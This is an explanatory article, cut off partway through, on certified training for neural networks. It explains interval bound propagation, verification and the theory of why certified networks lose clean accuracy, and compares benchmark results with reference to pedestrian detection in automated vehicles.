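# The accuracy cost of certified training for safety-critical perception

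## What is certified training, and what does it guarantee?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that engineers can prove their outputs are stable. The proof establishes only that, for a given image, the network's output stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. Researchers developed these methods in response to adversarial examples, which are images altered too faintly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. However, networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than conventionally trained networks do.

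Suppose a manufacturer of automated vehicles can choose between two pedestrian detectors. The conventional one finds more of the people in everyday street scenes, but nobody can rule out that some faint pattern of noise would make it miss one of them. The certified one comes with proofs that such noise leaves its output unchanged, but it misses more pedestrians on a clear day. Which car is safer depends on how many more pedestrians the certified detector misses, how often the changes covered by the proofs occur on the road, and how well the rest of the vehicle copes with a missed detection.

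### What a perception network does in a vehicle

A perception network turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings that the rest of the driving software can use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one arrangement, in which an encoder fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and outputs objects, their meaning and more abstract features. A second component uses that output to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. If the encoder's output omits a pedestrian, the prediction and plan will probably omit them too, unless another sensor or a later reading picks them up.

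Most research on certified training deals with a simpler task, image classification, in which the network assigns one label to a whole picture. A pedestrian detector has to find an unknown number of people and say where each one is. It outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the engineer discards every box scoring below a chosen threshold. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count a real pedestrian as found if the area shared by a remaining box and the pedestrian's true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. A pedestrian without a match is a false negative.

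Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall:

miss rate = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

Both numbers depend on the threshold, which is why *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, gives miss rates at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, so the detector misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. Feifel and colleagues call avoiding false negatives the main objective in an automated vehicle, but warn that "ghost" detections, boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, severely disrupt its operation. A manufacturer that accepts every low-confidence detection to recover lost recall therefore risks more of these disruptions.

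An average can also hide a dangerous miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a real driving scene with nine objects, of which the detector found five and raised no false alarms. Recall was 5/9, or about 56%, and precision (the share of detections that are real) was 100%. The paper's proposed metric gives the scene a score of zero because one of the four missed objects was a cyclist, and a collision would probably have killed them. Feifel and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres for an automatic emergency stop, so they evaluate clearly visible pedestrians nearer than that as a separate group. Two detectors with the same overall recall can perform quite differently on that group.

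### Local robustness and the radius ε

The proofs concern a property called local robustness. Take a classifier f that gives every class a numerical score, an image x, and the image's correct label y. Around x lies a perturbation set, the set of altered images that a guarantee is to cover. In nearly all the work on certified training it contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a radius ε:

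B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single pixel value. The network is locally robust at x if the correct class y gets the highest score on every image x′ in the set B(x, ε). Equivalently, the smallest margin in B(x, ε) is above zero, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring other class. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also uses this definition. A local robustness certificate is a proof that the network is locally robust for one x and one ε.

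Researchers usually state ε for images whose values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each number change by at most 2, or 0.8% of the range. A red value of 100 could become anything from 98 to 102. At ε = 8/255 the limit is 8, about 3% of the range, and the same value could become anything from 92 to 108. Each value can change independently, so one pixel can brighten while its neighbour darkens.

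Sets of this kind look small but contain a huge number of images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. At ε = 2/255, each value can take up to five settings, so one photograph has up to 5^3072 different 8-bit versions, a number with more than two thousand digits. No computer can try them all, so a proof has to cover every version without testing each one.

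### Accuracy with and without a proof

Researchers in this field score a classifier in three ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the network labels every input in the perturbation set correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share for which a given set of attacks finds no error. An attack is a program that searches the perturbation set for an input that the network mislabels.

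The true share of images on which a network is robust is usually unknown. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because a proof attempt can fail on an image that is in fact safe. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an attack can miss an error that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of a missed error in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small classifier of handwritten digits with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping it within the permitted set. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still labelled the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same set found an image that the network labelled "two".

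The gap between the two bounds can be very large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training, which uses attacked images and no proofs. At ε = 2/255, it withstood their attacks on 72.41% of test images. Their verifier, a program that attempts the proof, had 1,000 seconds per image and succeeded on none of the first ten, so they extrapolated and listed certified accuracy as roughly zero. The true robust share could therefore be almost anywhere between zero and 72%. They also trained a classifier with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. It was proven robust on 64.41% of the images and withstood attacks on 67.69%, which narrows the true share to a range of about three points. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of the adversarially trained network.

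### Training against the worst case

Conventional training adjusts a network's weights θ to make a loss L small on average, where L grows as the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. Training for robustness replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y) ]

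Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, which is NP-hard. The worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network. Every practical method therefore replaces the inner maximum with something easier to compute.

Adversarial training puts in the loss at the worst image that an attack happens to find. Since that image belongs to the set, its loss cannot exceed the true maximum. Certified training puts in a number that the true maximum cannot exceed, obtained by calculating limits on everything the network could output. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set the quantities in order:

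loss found by attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified bound

If training makes the certified upper bound on the network's loss for an image small, the true worst-case loss for that image is also small. A small loss under attack doesn't guarantee this, because a better attack may find a higher loss.

### Interval bound propagation, with a worked example

Today's leading methods get their bound from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. Two rules for computing these limits are enough for most image classifiers.

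An affine layer, such as a convolution, multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. If the input intervals have centres μ and radii r (half their widths), the output intervals have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radii depend on absolute values because a negative sign flips an interval but doesn't change its width.

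The other rule handles ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the two ends of the result.

Consider a toy network with two inputs, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and a radius ε = 0.1. Its hidden units are ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The margin in favour of the correct class is the first hidden unit minus the second, minus 0.1. On the unaltered input it equals 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the decision is correct. The rules give these intervals:

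| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | [0.1, 0.3] |
| x1 + x2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | [0.5, 0.9] |
| x1 − x2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] |
| Margin | 0.3 | 0.4 | [−0.1, 0.7] |

ReLU leaves both hidden intervals unchanged because they lie above zero. The lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so IBP cannot rule out a wrong decision.

The decision is nevertheless stable. When both hidden units are positive, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.1 = 2·x2 − 0.1. Since x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the true range is [0.1, 0.5], which is entirely positive. IBP gets −0.1 by pairing the smallest value of the first unit with the largest value of the second. These cannot occur together, because the first requires x1 = 0.4 and the second requires x1 = 0.6. IBP misses this because it computes an interval for each hidden unit and then treats the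 intervals as independent, even though the units share their inputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure in another small network, where the rival class trails by at least 0.3 throughout the perturbation set but the IBP bound allows it to lead by 0.6.

The same example illustrates the order of the three losses. With two classes, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). An attack that stopped halfway, at x2 = 0.15, would find a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The true worst case, a margin of 0.1, has a loss of 0.644. The IBP limit of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.744, which IBP training reduces.

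One way to lower it is to find weights for which IBP gives tight bounds. Suppose we replace the first hidden unit with ReLU(2·x2) and set the second to zero. Within this perturbation set, the new network computes the same margin as the old one, and IBP now returns its exact range, [0.1, 0.5], which proves that the margin stays positive. However, the two networks agree only where x1 is at least as large as x2. Where x1 is smaller, the old margin depends on x1 and the new one does not, so the new network has lost a distinction that might be necessary for classifying other images.

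Large networks adapt in a comparable way. After training CIFAR-10 classifiers with IBP, Gowal and colleagues tested whether a solver that uses far more compute could verify more images. At ε = 8/255, IBP alone could not prove the prediction correct and stable for 68.44% of test images, and the solver reduced that figure only to 67.96%. At ε = 2/255, the solver reduced it more, from 55.88% to 49.98%. IBP also takes little compute, about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, one round through the training data took 1.5 seconds with conventional training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training.

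Training on the IBP bound from the start tends to be unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, then raised ε to its target and moved half of the weight onto the bound. Newer methods instead combine the IBP loss with the loss on an attacked image. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the attack loss. The IBP loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss and the attack loss is a lower bound, so their mixture may fall on either side of it and no longer guarantees anything.

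### Proving stability after training

That doesn't weaken the guarantee, which comes from verification rather than training. A low loss on the training images proves nothing about a new image. A verifier takes the trained network, one image and one ε, and tries to prove that the margin stays positive. It doesn't change the network's weights, so an engineer can run it on any network, but on a conventionally trained one it tends to finish without an answer.

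Part of the reason is that the looseness in the toy example accumulates from layer to layer. IBP and related methods are incomplete verifiers, which may fail to prove a true statement. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, typically by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until each is simple enough to settle. The number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLU units that are on for some images in the perturbation set and off for others. In the toy network, neither hidden unit is unstable at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the verifier has to treat "second unit on" and "second unit off" separately. With k unstable units there can be up to 2^k combinations, and an image classifier has thousands of units.

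Certified training reduces the number of unstable neurons. In the CTBENCH experiments on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many as one trained with a recent form of adversarial training.

Even so, proofs still take a lot of computation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 proofs and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. The timeouts were concentrated on certain networks, which makes the networks harder to compare. A wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 60.28% with 14.33% of its images undecided, and a narrower one had 66.04% with 6.58% undecided. If all the undecided images were safe, the wide network would be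 more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

The proofs also depend on software and arithmetic. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a computer in a car rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that this rounding can move cases very close to the boundary to the other side. Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition's main track, the organisers logged 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner.

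Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, which works for networks too large for exact methods. The resulting certificate is probabilistic. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes it, the user chooses a failure probability, and the certified radius holds except with that probability.

### One input, one perturbation set

A certificate concerns one input and one perturbation set. It does not establish that the network will detect a pedestrian.

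Researchers know the correct labels for a test set, so they can require a proof to cover correctness as well as stability. On the road, where no label is available, a verifier can prove at most that the output would have been the same for every image within ε of the one the camera took. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, makes this distinction in its definition of certification, which establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the unaltered image, a proof of stability shows that it would also miss the pedestrian in every image within ε. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly stable at any radius, but it is right only 0.1% of the time on a benchmark with 1,000 equally common classes.

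A certified accuracy of 64% describes a set of test photographs and does not guarantee anything about a particular new image. Each new image needs its own proof, and Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE cars have 29 cameras that each produce a stream of different images. A check with IBP might be fast enough to run while driving, but a search that takes up to 1,000 seconds is too slow.

Certifying a detector also requires defining what counts as an unchanged output. The 2026 competition included a version of YOLOv2, a well-known object detector, with a much smaller core. It was trained adversarially, without certified training. The property to prove was that, under any permitted change to the image, at least one box would still predict the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The property applied to the network's raw output, before overlapping boxes are merged. The images were 52 × 52 pixels,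 while the street scenes on which Feifel and colleagues tested their pedestrian detectors were 1024 × 2048, nearly 800 times as many pixels.

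## Why does certified training lower clean accuracy?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The bounds on the network's outputs may be so loose that training penalises the network for errors it could never make. Training may also tighten the bounds by excluding weights that the network needs. Or robustness and accuracy may conflict in the images, because some of the detail that best distinguishes the classes is also the easiest to disturb. Better methods could reduce the accuracy lost to the first two causes, but could not remove a conflict in the data. The evidence comes from image classifiers, some of which were trained with adversarial rather than certified training, and none of it comes from pedestrian detectors.

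### How interval errors build up

In the toy network of the previous section, the IBP interval for the margin was twice as wide as the true range. The extra width comes from x1, which reaches the margin along two paths, one through each hidden unit. Multiplying the weights along each path gives +1 through the first unit and −1 through the second, so the contributions cancel and x1 has no effect on the margin. For x2, both contributions are +1, which add up to 2. With ε = 0.1, the margin can therefore move by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in either direction. IBP ignores the signs and counts 2 for each input, which gives (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4.

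Mao and colleagues, in their analysis of IBP, give the general rule for networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2:

exact radius = |W2 W1| ε

IBP radius = |W2| |W1| ε

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel, whereas IBP prevents this by taking absolute values first. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact, 0.5 in the toy network, and close to 0 when the intervals are too wide to be useful.

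The errors grow quickly with the size of the network. With 500 hidden units, there are 500 paths from each input to each output. If the weights are random, most contributions cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of paths, while the IBP total grows in proportion to the number of paths. Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056 for this case, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Each further pair of layers can multiply the tightness by about 0.056 again. Six layers of this width would have a tightness of at most 0.056³, so the intervals would be more than 5,000 times too wide.

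Those figures describe untrained linear networks, but adversarial training hardly increases tightness in real networks. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD attacks at 2/255, and its tightness was 0.001.

### What tight bounds demand of the weights

IBP training narrows the intervals by changing the weights. A variant of the toy network shows this step by step. Let the hidden units be ReLU(a·x1 + x2 + 0.3) and ReLU(a·x1 − x2 + 0.3), where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The margin is again the first unit minus the second, minus 0.1. Both units stay on throughout the perturbation set, so the margin equals 2·x2 − 0.1 whatever the value of a. The IBP interval, however, depends on a:

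| Weight a | True range of the margin | IBP interval | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.7] | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0, 0.6] | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.05, 0.55] | 0.80 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] | 1.00 |

Lowering *a* reduces the IBP loss without changing this decision. Once *a* falls below 0.5, IBP can prove that the decision is stable, and at *a* = 0 its interval is exact. But at *a* = 0 the hidden units contain no information about x1, which other classes might depend on.

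Mao and colleagues derived the conditions under which IBP makes no error, a property they call propagation invariance. A two-layer linear network has this property if and only if, for every input and output, all nonzero contributions along the paths between them have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² overall effects of inputs on outputs can have a freely chosen sign. For d = 500, that is 999 out of 250,000.

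Suppose that a tall, narrow outline should raise the scores of both "pedestrian" and "lamp post", while a visible face should raise "pedestrian" and lower "lamp post". A two-layer linear network with exact intervals and no zero weights cannot have this pattern of three positive effects and one negative, because if two features' effects on one score have the same sign, their effects on every other score must also match in sign. With zero weights, the network can have the pattern, because one hidden unit can respond only to the outline and another only to the face. That takes more units, which is one reason to expect wide networks to do better.

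The condition becomes stricter with more layers. It is exact only for linear networks, but a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. In a small digit classifier, Mao and colleagues found that a tightness estimate based on this assumption differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% within the training radius.

Training pushes networks towards propagation invariance. The table gives results for the same four-layer architecture on CIFAR-10. SABR is a certified training method that passes intervals through the network for only a small part of the perturbation set.

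| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as the intervals get tighter. At 2/255, IBP also has lower certified accuracy than SABR, so it restricts the weights more than the proofs require, since a stronger verifier can complete many proofs that IBP alone cannot. Mao and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the size of the region that SABR passes through the network. As they shrank the region from the full radius to 40%, clean and certified accuracy both rose. When they shrank it further, certified accuracy started to fall.

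The restriction also makes it harder to fit the training images. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. Extra layers normally help a network fit its training data, but here the share peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Widening the networks raised the share steadily but helped only slightly on test images. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network at 2/255 increased clean accuracy from 67.93% to 68.06%.

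### What interval proofs can and cannot achieve

A network can classify accurately and have tight intervals, so a lack of such networks does not make any of the accuracy loss permanent. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box of inputs matches the function's true range to within δ. How tight the intervals are depends on the choice of weights. In one of the paper's examples, two networks compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

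It follows that for any accurate and robust network, there is a nearly identical network whose robustness IBP can prove. However, the theorem provides no way to train that second network and no practical limit on its size. The proof divides the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each one from small bumps on a grid over the input space. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two cells per axis would have 2^3072 cells.

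*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be negative at the outer points and positive at the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can be robust at every radius below 1, and such networks are easy to construct. The paper proves that, for every such network, interval bound propagation (IBP) fails to certify robustness at some radius below 1.

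A network that is robust at every radius below 1 has a negative output just to the left of −1 and a positive one just to the right, so its output at −1 is exactly zero. By the same reasoning, its output at 1 is also zero. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two separate points, the bounds IBP computes for some interval strictly between them include that output. So on some interval inside (−1, 1), the network's output is always positive, but IBP cannot rule out zero.

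The two theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem lets the network depend on the radius, and no single network has to work at every radius below 1. If the radius is 0.99, for example, some continuous function equals 1 within 0.99 of the middle point and −1 within 0.99 of the outer points. By the approximation theorem, a network exists that IBP can certify at that radius. For any fixed network, though, IBP's proof fails at some radius below 1.

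Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That seems too strong, because experiments use radii far below the limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. Half of that is about 27/255, whereas the usual test radii are 2/255 and 8/255.

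Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. When nine or more points are spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, IBP cannot certify any such network even at a radius of 0.5, although truly robust ones exist for any number of points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) also proves an approximation theorem. Mirman and colleagues credit it with showing that two hidden layers are enough to avoid this limit, and that converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

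Some theory addresses whether training can find suitable weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that if ε is small enough, IBP training of a wide enough two-layer network will, with high probability, reach zero robust error on the training images. But the largest ε the proof allows shrinks at least as fast as 1/n³, where n is the number of training images. For larger ε, the proof gives no guarantee, however wide the network is. It also covers only the training images, so it does not predict clean accuracy on new ones.

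*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) still cites both the approximation theorem and the impossibility results as established. Its own theory addresses a different problem, how intervals evolve in recurrent networks as the input gets longer.

### The paradox of certified training

One possible remedy is to compute tighter bounds with a linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and tracks how the units depend on the inputs. On the toy network, the contributions of x1 would then cancel, giving the exact range. On conventionally trained networks, linear relaxations prove more images robust than IBP does.

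In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with several relaxations tighter than IBP and mostly got worse results than with IBP. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 86.8% with IBP, 70.2% with CROWN, the tightest relaxation they compared, and 69.8% with DeepZ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 29.0% with IBP and 22.8% with DeepZ. A hybrid of CROWN and IBP narrowly beat IBP in one test, on clothing images. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports the same pattern for clean accuracy.

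This is called a paradox because tighter bounds should never make training worse. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, on any network, so training with it would do at least as well if the search for the best weights were perfect. Jovanović and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to gradient descent, the step-by-step search that training uses, and identify two properties that interfere with it.

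One reason is that the bounds used in training can be discontinuous in the network's parameters. Take an output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on the range of its input. It switches lines at w = 0, so its lower bound on the output drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past 0. The gradient before the switch doesn't reflect this drop, so gradient descent can cross w = 0 and fail to recover.

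The other property is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, but they are ratios of polynomials in the size of a weight change. With two ReLU layers of 100 units each, the degree of those polynomials can reach 60,000, while IBP's bounds have degree 1. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

All the relaxations that did worse than IBP have at least one of these faults. Jovanović and colleagues designed modified relaxations to fix the faults, but none outperformed IBP, because fixing one property usually damaged another. We therefore cannot tell from their experiments how much each fault contributes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* supports the general explanation, since it makes tight relaxations usable in training by smoothing the loss. Loose bounds are part of the cause, but switching to tighter ones will not restore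 the accuracy on its own.

### Is there a conflict in the data?

In the table above, adversarial training at 2/255 left a clean accuracy of 81.2% and IBP training 63.0%. Both aim at robustness on the same images, so most of that 18-point difference probably comes from making the network's robustness provable. A conflict between robustness and accuracy in the images themselves would lower the accuracy of every robust classifier, whether or not anyone tried to prove its robustness. The adversarially trained network might be less robust than it looks, but in the CTBENCH experiments the adversarially trained classifier also withstood attacks on more images than the certified one.

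A conflict in the data could still explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which such a conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

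With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the average then points to the wrong label. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

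Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for the data distribution they study, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

Yang and colleagues dispute that photographs resemble this construction. For a perfectly accurate classifier to be robust at radius ε, images of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. They checked this on four datasets:

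| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image changed by up to r is still at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. The theorem doesn't apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because the classes in that task overlap.

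The result shows that robustness need not reduce accuracy on these datasets, but it doesn't provide a usable classifier. Finding the nearest possible image of a class requires knowing every image that belongs to it, which is what a network is supposed to learn. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks can create a false sense of security. Street scenes contain distant pedestrians only a few pixels wide, and nobody has shown that these are as well separated from posts and shadows as the classes in these datasets are from each other.

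Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss seen in practice to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of unaltered test images, compared with 93.81% of test images for a conventional network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the adversarially trained network's test accuracy to 85.20%. Dropout may help certified training less, since IBP makes even the training images harder to fit.

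Other theoretical work explains how a robust classifier could exist but be hard to obtain. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks that a simple classifier can solve accurately, but that require a far more complex classifier, perhaps exponentially so, to solve robustly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) considers what can be learned from examples. It cites human vision as evidence that classification can be both accurate and robust, then describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A perfectly accurate classifier is easy to learn for any of these tasks, because the sign of one coordinate gives the label. The paper cautions that these two facts don't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

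Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that certified accuracy has a hard limit. Some images are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a dog from behind that looks like a cat, and even the best possible classifier will get some of them wrong. Requiring the same answer across a perturbation set spreads each class over nearby images, so the classes overlap more. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with the 62.84% that the best method had reached by 2023 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

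Their argument and the measurements by Yang and colleagues don't directly contradict each other, because a dataset that gives each image a single label hides ambiguity. But the ceiling is hard to reconcile with human vision, since a change of 2/255 is too faint to notice and is unlikely to make a quarter or more of all photographs ambiguous. The estimate may soon be tested directly, because the narrower CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition is already within 1.5 points of the ceiling at 2/255. If a quarter of the network's undecided images prove to be safe, it will exceed the ceiling.

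## How much accuracy is lost today?

On small photographs, the best current certified training methods reduce clean accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 35 to 38 points at 8/255. Both figures come from image classifiers, and no comparable benchmark exists for pedestrian detectors.

Melis and colleagues compiled most of the figures below in the 2026 paper that introduced AD-CERT, a certified training method. The conventional row comes from the CTBENCH experiments of Mao and colleagues. Every network has the same seven-layer architecture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

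| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 91.27 / not given | 91.27 / not given | 47.96 / not given |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
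| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The loss looks larger when counted in mistakes. Out of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the conventional network mislabels about 87. At 2/255, the CC-DIST network mislabels about 185 and the AD-CERT network about 208, more than twice as many. At 8/255, the number of mistakes is about five times that of the conventional network.

On Tiny ImageNet, CC-DIST's accuracy is within 4.2 points of the conventional network's, but the radius is only 1/255 and the conventional network classifies fewer than half the images correctly. On handwritten digits, almost no accuracy is lost. Conventional training reaches 99.50%, while AD-CERT reaches 99.25% at ε = 0.1 and 98.85% at ε = 0.3. The accuracy lost to certified training therefore depends heavily on the task and the radius, and no single percentage can be applied to street scenes.

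The table also shows more progress at 2/255 than at 8/255. From IBP to AD-CERT, clean accuracy at 2/255 rose by 11.7 points and certified accuracy by 9.1. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and certified accuracy by only 0.6.

### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

SABR eases IBP's restrictions on the weights by bounding only a small part of the perturbation set. For each image, an attack searches for the altered version with the highest loss. SABR moves this version towards the original image, just far enough for a box of radius λε around it (with λ between 0 and 1) to fit inside the perturbation set. It then passes only this box through the network.

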